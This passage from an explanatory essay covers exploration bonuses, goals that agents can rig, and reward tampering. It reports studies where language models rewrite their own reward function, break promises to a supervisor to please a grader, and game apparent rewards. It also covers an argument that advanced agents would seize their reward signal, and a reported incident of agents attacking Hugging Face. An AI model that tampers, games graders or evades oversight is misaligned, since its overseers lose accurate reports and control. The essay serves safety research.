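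### Adding a bonus to an uncorrected score

A bonus for uncertainty can make the optimizer's curse worse. A bonus of one standard deviation of test error raises the score of the carefully tested project A from 10 to 11 and that of the roughly tested project B from 11 to 15, though their corrected estimates are 9 and 6.2. An agent that trusts raw scores would fund B even without the bonus, but the bonus widens B's apparent lead from 1 point to 4.

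The bonus also causes new mistakes. A project that scored 8 on the rough test has a corrected estimate of 5.6, and even its raw score is below A's. The bonus raises its score to 12, which is above A's.

The table shows how much value an agent loses when it repeatedly chooses between two new projects from the usual population, one given the careful test and the other given the rough test. Choosing at random would give an average true value of 5.

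| What the agent ranks by | How often it picks the roughly tested project | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 50% | 5.80 |
| Raw score | 50% | 5.64 |
| Raw score plus 1 standard deviation | 73% | 5.53 |
| Raw score plus 3 standard deviations | 96% | 5.13 |

An agent that selects projects by raw score already favours those whose scores are too high by mistake, and the bonus gives every roughly tested project a further advantage. With a bonus of three standard deviations, the agent does little better than chance.

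If the agent corrects the scores first, a large enough bonus for the remaining uncertainty can still make it fund B, but the bonus no longer adds to an error in the scores.

### When the bonus outweighs the task

Designers usually multiply the bonus by a weight and add it to the task reward. If the weight is too large, the agent prioritizes exploration over the task.

Early results from Atari games were encouraging. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reported that, across 60 games, agents with a count-based bonus eventually outperformed agents without one. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues added four kinds of bonus to the same, stronger learning algorithm and compared the results with a much simpler method, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action.

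In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, agents using three of the four bonuses reached about 5,000 points, while the simple method did poorly. In six other games classed as hard to explore, the bonuses brought no visible improvement, and in one of them the simple method did clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses improved a few scores and lowered others by about as much. Tuning two of the bonuses on easier games didn't change these results, and five times as much training on the hard games didn't help. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspect that researchers had mistaken success in one game for general progress.

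A novelty bonus can reward a language model for writing nonsense, because nonsense is improbable. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherently. It adds that most methods give the bonus a fixed weight, which may not suit other tasks or later stages of training.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to prevent this while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. A program checked the answers, and the model earned a bonus for answers that it had itself considered improbable. The bonus could never exceed a set fraction of the ordinary reward, so a wrong answer with a negative reward stayed negative. The researchers also varied how the weight changed during training:

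| Weight of the bonus during training | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7% |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| Stays high, then drops abruptly | 50.6% |

The constant bonus didn't improve average accuracy, and it seems to have narrowed what the model could solve. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell on all three tests for which Dai and colleagues report it. The randomness of the model's answers kept fluctuating, and training never stabilized. The best schedule gained 2.4 points, a modest improvement given that it was measured on a single small model and that two of the four tests have only 30 problems each.

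Dai and colleagues first tried to count how often the model had used each line of reasoning, but their method put most answers into the same few groups, so the counts were almost useless. A bonus for disagreement among several predictions of the final reward worked better. With 16 predictions, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6% under a different training algorithm.

Other methods restrict which kinds of novelty are rewarded. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty that stops a few very improbable words or word fragments from dominating the curiosity reward. *ExTra* (2026) compares each answer with earlier answers to the same problem and rewards novelty only if the answer is correct, so the model gets no bonus for new kinds of wrong answers. This depends on a reliable check for correctness. If the check uses a flawed reward model, the bonus will also reward new kinds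 of wrong answers that the reward model scores as correct.

### Exploring until disaster

Theorists often want an agent to be asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any environment it will eventually do as well as possible from its position at that point, even if it got there through mistakes it can't undo. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. By "incapacitated" they mean that the agent no longer has any recurring opportunity to cause its own destruction.

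The proof depends on the fact that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some course of action ten times and then gives it up forever. Its observations can't rule out a world in which an eleventh attempt would bring the maximum reward at every later step. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent must make the eleventh attempt, and by the same reasoning the twelfth. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

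The theorem assumes that the agent never finds a way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, since that would give it a reason to stop exploring. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, which is reasonable for a video game that restarts but not for a surgical robot. The upper-confidence rule has the same danger on a smaller scale because it keeps returning to every action, so an action with a fixed chance of catastrophe will eventually cause one.

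The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster would happen, and it might come long after any real agent has stopped running. Its definition of incapacity also includes an agent whose designers have permanently kept it away from anything that could destroy it, which many designers would consider a success.

An agent that weighs the value of information against the risk can decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. At first, trying the risky action once raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, trying again would lower it to 0.46 or less, so the agent stops trying. It may miss a large reward this way, but Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable.

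One proposed agent leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. The more the agent expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers shrinks to zero. The mentor must still know which experiments are too dangerous to try, and the agent is not guaranteed to discover anything better than the mentor's methods.

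### Curiosity as a rival goal

A bonus may also leave an agent valuing new information for its own sake. For example, a medical AI might care about its patients but also be curious about how a rare disease develops without treatment. Its curiosity would give it a reason to withhold treatment, and whether it did so would depend on which motive was stronger. On this view, a curiosity drive can make an AI more capable, but it competes with what people value.

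An agent doesn't need a novelty or information bonus to look for information. A doctor who wants to cure a patient will read a tedious textbook if it might help, and a chess program can learn to protect its queen without a bonus for keeping it. An AI whose only goal was to help its patients would investigate a disease whenever the findings might improve their treatment.

Early in training, however, an agent doesn't yet know which information is useful, so a curiosity bonus may be essential. Designers could perhaps remove the bonus once the agent can judge for itself. One objection is that an agent without curiosity might fail to notice when circumstances change. But a capable agent would have a practical reason to watch for changes, because missing them would hurt its performance. Removing the bonus may not remove a drive that training has already instilled.

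### Bonuses that an agent can't collect repeatedly

A designer can keep a bonus from becoming a rival goal by paying for changes in a quantity called potential. Each situation has a potential, which measures how desirable it is, and each step pays

bonus = γ × (new potential) − (old potential)

where γ is the factor by which a step of delay multiplies rewards. When the agent adds up its discounted bonuses over an endless run, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. As long as the potential stays within fixed limits, the total is the same whatever the agent does.

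An ordinary bonus of 30 would send the caterpillar to the bush even when a 2% chance of food makes the trip a mistake. Suppose instead that the bonus comes from a potential that rises from 0 to 30 on the caterpillar's first visit to the bush and stays at 30. With γ at 0.95, the move adds 0.95 × 30 − 0 = 28.5 to the caterpillar's reward. Every later step adds 0.95 × 30 − 30 = −1.5, and the discounted total of these penalties is −28.5. They cancel the initial bonus, so staying on the weed is still the best plan.

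Such a bonus can still help an agent learn. Many learning algorithms respond to an immediate reward long before they have learned an action's later consequences, so a well-chosen potential can guide the agent in the meantime.

In the original version of this method, the potential depends only on the agent's current situation. Lidayan and colleagues let it depend on everything the agent has experienced, so it can reflect both the value of opportunity and the value of information. They prove that a bonus of this form never changes which learning strategy is best in an unknown environment, and that no other form of bonus guarantees this in every problem.

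The researchers tested this on a system that trains learning agents. Each agent had ten pulls to divide between two levers, one that gave a reward 10% of the time and one that did so 90% of the time. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever gave a reward first. Using this count as a potential helped the system find the best strategy sooner. When the researchers gave the count directly as a bonus instead, the system learned to stay with the first lever that gave a reward, even if it was the worse one.

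Ordinary reinforcement learning needs stricter conditions, because training usually consists of separate episodes. The potential at the end of an episode has no later term to cancel it, so it could favour one policy over another. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this effect eventually becomes negligible if the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training. Such a potential can rise noticeably only a limited number of times. After that, any policy that maximises the combined reward also nearly maximises the real reward.

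The number of different levers an agent has tried meets both conditions. In a test with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, using this number as the potential made the agent try more levers, and it still settled on the right one. A bonus for varied choices made the agent keep switching between the right lever and useless ones.

Mountain Car is a harder test. A car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on a hill, but it must first back up the opposite slope to build momentum. It loses 1 point per step until it reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues compared three bonuses, with ten runs for each:

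- A direct bonus for the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley made it travel further early in training. The car later learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it ended the episode and stopped the payments.
- A potential equal to the current distance caused no such problem but didn't help. The researchers suspect that the car was put off by the negative payments it received whenever it rolled back.
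- A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, made the car explore further. It learned to reach the flag sooner than it did without a bonus.

The noisy TV problem has a similar remedy. Lidayan and colleagues split the prediction-error bonus into two potentials. One is the error a fixed model makes in each place, which draws the agent toward unfamiliar places. The other is the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching the TV can't raise that accuracy indefinitely, and the agent can't increase its total reward by continuing to watch.

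Potential-based bonuses leave several problems unsolved. The guarantee for ordinary reinforcement learning applies only from some unspecified point late in training, so it doesn't prevent a dangerous experiment before then. If the designer's reward is a flawed proxy, the agent will still learn the policy that is best for that proxy. If the agent has no other reward, the first type of guarantee gives it no direction, because every plan has the same total. The designer must also find a useful potential, since a harmless one may not help, as with the car's current distance.

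### Bonuses that fade

A simpler remedy is to reduce the bonus over time. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, every schedule that reduced the bonus's weight did better than keeping it constant. But a bonus can also fade too early. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* found that in Atari games a bonus proportional to 1/√n did well, while one proportional to 1/n performed poorly, perhaps because it shrank too abruptly. The best schedule in Dai and colleagues' experiment also dropped abruptly, but only after a long period at full strength, so both results favour strong exploration at the start.

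Some bonuses shrink over time without a schedule to reduce them. Dai and colleagues rewarded disagreement among predictions, which fell steadily as the model saw more similar answers. Prediction error doesn't reliably fall in this way, because noise can keep it high.

If the bonus fades on a fixed schedule, the designer has to guess when the agent has explored enough. If the bonus ends too soon, the agent may settle on a poor policy, and if it ends too late, the agent wastes training on novelty. Fading also can't undo harm the agent caused while the bonus was high. If the environment changes after the bonus is gone, an agent that doesn't calculate the value of information has little reason to start exploring again.

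## What goes wrong when the agent can influence what it learns about its goals?

An agent that learns its goal from people may be able to change the answer it gets, by choosing whom to ask or affecting what they say. It can then end up with a goal that is easy to achieve instead of the one people wanted it to have. Learning about other things doesn't usually change the answer. For example, the caterpillar learns whether there is food in the bush by visiting it, but the visit doesn't put food there.

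### Discovering a goal or deciding it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that act on a reward function, the rule that assigns rewards, while still learning it. In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success comes more easily in banking, so becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 if the parent says banker, while becoming a doctor gives only 1 if the parent says doctor.

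If the parents agree, the child learns something by asking either of them. But if the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a career, and a child who wants the most reward will ask the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if no policy shifts the expected learned goal. That expectation is

sum over histories of P(history, given the policy) × (average goal, given that history)

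where a history is everything the agent does and observes. Goals here are reward functions, so one can average them like numbers. Suppose the mother has a 70% chance of saying "banker" and the father a 40% chance. Asking the mother is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and asking the father is worth 4.6, so the child can rig the process even without knowing either answer. In an unriggable process, the agent may expect to change its mind, but it cannot push the change in a direction it prefers. London and Mohseni's theorem about reflection needed a similar assumption.

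A process is uninfluenceable if the learned goal depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about those facts:

P(goal, given history) = sum over possible worlds of P(goal, given world) × P(world, given history)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose a child learns its goal by asking one of its parents, and each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Asking either one gives a 50% chance of each goal, so the child cannot rig the process. But if the parents would give different answers, the child's goal depends on which of them it asks, and no fact about the world settles which goal is right.

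Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that changes its goal to having its opponent win. Whether or not it presses the switch, its goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would win half its games by trying to win and could lose 99% of them by trying to lose, pressing the switch raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99, even though it then pursues the opposite of what its designers wanted.

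Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible worlds is rich enough, every unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. The matching process may involve strange goals, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. So even if an agent cannot influence its goal, its designers must check that the right facts determine it.

Riggable processes can also make an agent waste reward. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal. A child who knows the parents' answers will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better whether the goal was to be a banker or a doctor. An agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy when another would certainly have been better under every goal it might learn.

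### The counterfactual remedy

Suppose an agent is instructed to pursue whatever goal someone writes on a note in an envelope. If the note is already there, the agent can only learn what the goal is. If someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest instead instructing the agent to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own note, but it would learn nothing from doing so about the goal that person would have written.

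They tested this remedy in a small simulated grid. The agent can walk to some money, which earns 10 points under the banker goal, or to a stethoscope, which earns 1 point under the doctor goal. It loses 0.1 points with each step. The mother stands further away than the father. A standard agent gives both goals equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the goal that parent names. A counterfactual agent pursues the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother. The table shows the true reward of the best policy each agent could learn, assuming the mother's answer is correct.

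| What the agent knows about the parents' answers | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on either career with equal probability | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it asks. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second case, the standard agent avoids both parents. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10 points, so it expects 4.9 points from taking it. In the third case, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and expects 5.2 points, more than twice what it actually gets.

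The second case is consistent with Good's theorem, even though the agent refuses nearly free information. Good assumed that learning doesn't change the agent's values, but here asking a question would change the agent's goal even if it already knew the answer.

Some of the counterfactual agent's advantage comes from the assumption that the mother's answer is correct. If the father were the better judge, the counterfactual agent would pursue the wrong goal in the third case whenever the parents disagreed. The wasted steps in the first case don't depend on this assumption, since both agents end up at the money.

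### What an information bonus adds

Suppose a designer gives the standard agent a bonus for becoming more certain of its goal. Before the agent asks a parent, each career has a 50% chance, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking either parent removes that uncertainty, even if the agent already knew what both would say, so the agent can get the bonus without learning anything. The bonus is also the same whichever parent it asks, so the agent still prefers to ask the mother.

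A bonus can also help. When both parents would say "doctor", asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope is worth 0.7 points, but the agent expects 4.9 from avoiding the question. A bonus above 4.2 points would make it ask, raising its true reward from −0.1 to 0.7.

The danger is greater when some answers leave less uncertainty than others. An assistant might think a client is equally likely to want any of four versions of a report, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A careful conversation would narrow them down to two, removing 1 bit. But the assistant could instead ask, "Shall I send the short one?" A busy client would say yes to almost any version, and if the assistant treats that yes as final, the question removes both bits. A bonus for certainty would therefore be twice as large for the leading question, even though the short report is right only a quarter of the time and a guess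 after the conversation would be right half the time.

The bonus would not have this effect if the assistant treated the client's wish as a fact that its question cannot change, and knew how readily clients agree. If clients would say yes whatever they wanted, a yes provides 0 bits of information. The bonus should therefore use a realistic model of how people answer, and measure how much the agent learns about a fixed fact rather than how settled its goal has become.

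An agent can also become more certain of what a person wants by changing the person. A news app that showed a reader only football might narrow the reader's interests until they were easy to predict. The app's certainty would then be justified, but it would have created the preference it was supposed to discover. A designer could instead have the app try to learn what the reader would have liked without its influence, although that is much harder to observe.

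### Tampering with rewards

An agent may also interfere with the process that calculates its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how the agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables can affect one another. An agent can have a reason to influence something in order to get reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward, though such a path doesn't guarantee that the agent has a reason.

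Designers want rewards to depend on the agent's actions in this way:

action → state of the world → reward

But if the agent can alter the program that calculates its reward, there is another path:

action → later reward function → later reward

In one of their examples, an agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. By mistake, its initial reward function pays for rocks and penalises diamonds. A user corrects this if the agent passes by, and a special tile lets the agent change the settings itself. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues compare it with four other designs:

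| How the agent chooses | What it does |
|---|---|
| Judges plans by its current reward function, and considers how a change would affect its later choices | Avoids the user and the tile, and collects rocks |
| Judges plans by its current reward function, and plans as if that function would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed intended goal | Visits the user early, then collects diamonds |
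| Pursues the goal the user would have set if it had gone straight to the user and stayed there | Collects diamonds |

The first design has no reason to set the rewards to +1, but it has a reason to protect a mistaken goal from correction. The second has no reason to do either, although it can't prepare for changes to its goal. The other two can plan ahead for what they might learn, but both may ignore a genuine correction. An agent that learns from evidence will ignore one that it wrongly considers uninformative, and the counterfactual agent will ignore one that the user would not have made in the imagined situation.

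Treating corrections as evidence also requires the designer to specify how people's behaviour relates to what they want. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this relationship from data, and a wrong model can mislead it. Rohin Shah raised the same difficulty about uncertain goals.

An agent can also falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the example, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of what the camera shows. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures would not believe it had collected the diamonds in them. This approach works only if the designers can interpret the agent's beliefs and the agent has seen enough to form accurate ones.

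### Would a capable agent test its reward signal?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that ordinary learning would lead a sufficiently advanced agent to tamper with its reward. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as matching either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit equally well until something comes between the box and the camera.

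The agent could find out what determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the paper, because the signal comes from the camera. An agent that wants as much reward as possible would then try to control what the camera sees, and would no longer need to improve the world.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out what the argument assumes:

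- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't consider the camera explanation far less likely than the box explanation from the start.
- It can test the two explanations cheaply.
- It is able to gain lasting control of the signal if it tries.

For example, suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera explanation a 10% chance, and it loses one step's reward, 0.6 points, by running the test. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can then gain an extra 0.4 points at every later step by showing the camera a 1. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 points per step, so the test is worthwhile if more than 15 steps remain. If the agent gave the camera explanation only a one-in-a-million chance, more than 1.5 million steps would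 have to remain.

With an information bonus, the agent would need fewer later steps in which to use the result before such a test was worthwhile. The test removes about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so a bonus of 2 points per bit would add 0.94 points, enough to justify the test even with no later steps. The agent would earn the same bonus per bit for learning how to control the signal as for learning what people want.

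Cohen gives a chess program as a case where the argument probably fails. "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a computer on Earth that evaluates the game, and the program has no obvious way to test which explanation is correct through its chess moves.

The interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that the rewards it receives while the camera is covered don't count. Cohen replied that the agent might learn only that reward matches what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. He thought it might still be worth studying whether many such exceptions could make this explanation too complicated for an agent to consider.

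In a short explainer in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would keep using energy to make its control of the camera slightly more secure, eventually leaving none for people. This conclusion depends heavily on the last assumption in the list and on the agent caring about rewards far into the future. An agent that considers only its next few rewards has little to gain from the test or from lasting control.

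### Do trained agents pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objects that training an agent with rewards need not make it want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If people press a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, they strengthen its habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in the bin. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training, but nobody has yet rewarded it for seeking button presses.

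The agent may even have a reason not to press the button. If it has come to value putting rubbish away, it can foresee that pressing the button repeatedly would train it to value the button instead, and the rubbish would stay on the floor. Many people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the bin. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their overriding goal.

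The two arguments mainly concern different agents. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that explicitly plans to maximise its future reward, and Turner accepts that an ideal agent of this kind would seize control of its reward. Turner's objection concerns agents produced by a common family of training methods, which adjust a policy directly in response to the rewards it receives. Turner expected intelligent agents to care about reward somewhat but not primarily, and had not yet analysed language models that are trained this way after learning from large amounts of text. Such models have read about graders and rewards before this training starts, so they may already have thoughts about graders that the training could strengthen.

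Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about a grader change what it does, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing tasks.

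In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% if it had learned the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. As training went on, the models also sided with the grader more on neutral questions of coding style. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and an invented European law, changed comparatively little.

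Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (summary by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a far smaller change in Kimi K2.5, which also seemed to have learned the cheating habit less thoroughly.

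These results weaken the claim that reward only shapes habits, because the late model's honesty depended on what it believed about its grader. They do not show that reward was its final goal, since a model might also please a grader to protect some other goal, and the experiment gives no way to distinguish the two. Højmark and colleagues also stress that this behaviour depends on context, so a model that follows graders in coding tests may not do so in ordinary conversation.

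Evidence of actual tampering is more limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training against cheating didn't eliminate the behavior. The review notes that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained on four games with loopholes, one of which involved reward tampering, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

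Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of older safety tests. In one, an agent gets reward for tomatoes that look watered, and it can make them look watered without watering them. GPT-5-mini collected an average apparent reward of 13.26 but a true reward of 3.41. For one of the Qwen3 models, both figures were 5.01. The prompts didn't explain the task, so a gap may reflect confusion as well as exploitation. When they trained smaller models on some of the other tests, the gap between apparent and true reward widened.

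In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to understand how they were scored.

### Keeping measurement apart from action

A designer can fix in advance whom the agent asks, what it asks and when. If a coin toss decides which parent the child must consult, the child can't pick the parent who will give the easier goal. The consultation must also be compulsory, because the standard agent in the grid rigged its goal by never asking. Fixing these choices may slow the agent down, as it did for the counterfactual agent that had to consult the more distant mother. It can also leave the agent asking a badly chosen question.

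People will want to change the learning process when it works badly, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that learns about a fixed goal but plans as if the learning process would never change. Such an agent would have no reason to cause or prevent a change that people wanted to make.

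Another approach is to collect feedback that the agent cannot select. Suppose a person would rate honest work 7 and tampering 2, but an agent that tampers can raise the next rating to 10. If the person rates what the agent just did, tampering gets 10 and honest work gets 7, so training favours tampering. Now suppose the person instead rates a proposal drawn at random, regardless of what the agent just did. If the agent tampers half the time, proposals to work honestly get an average rating of (7 + 10)/2 = 8.5 and proposals to tamper get (2 + 10)/2 = 6. Training now favours honest work, because tampering is equally likely to inflate the rating of either kind of proposal.

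Everitt and colleagues list this kind of method, called decoupled feedback, among the existing ideas for learning the right reward function. People must judge proposals before seeing the results, which is difficult if the proposals are complicated. The method also becomes less reliable if the agent can raise only the ratings given to tampering.

Even an agent that can't influence its goal may try to learn about it in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The agent wants to learn the answer, not change it, so making the learning process uninfluenceable doesn't remove the motive. An information bonus would strengthen it. A designer can limit the agent to an approved set of questions, which would exclude experiments on its own reward signal, such as covering the camera. The designer can also cap how many questions the agent asks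 and give any bonus only for what it learns from them.

Such limits work only if the agent can't get around them. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable, so they prefer designs that remove the reason to tamper. Cohen and colleagues discuss several candidates, including agents that consider only the near future, imitate people or avoid risk, but have concerns about each. For example, an agent that ignores the distant future has less reason to seize its reward signal, but it is less useful for long projects.
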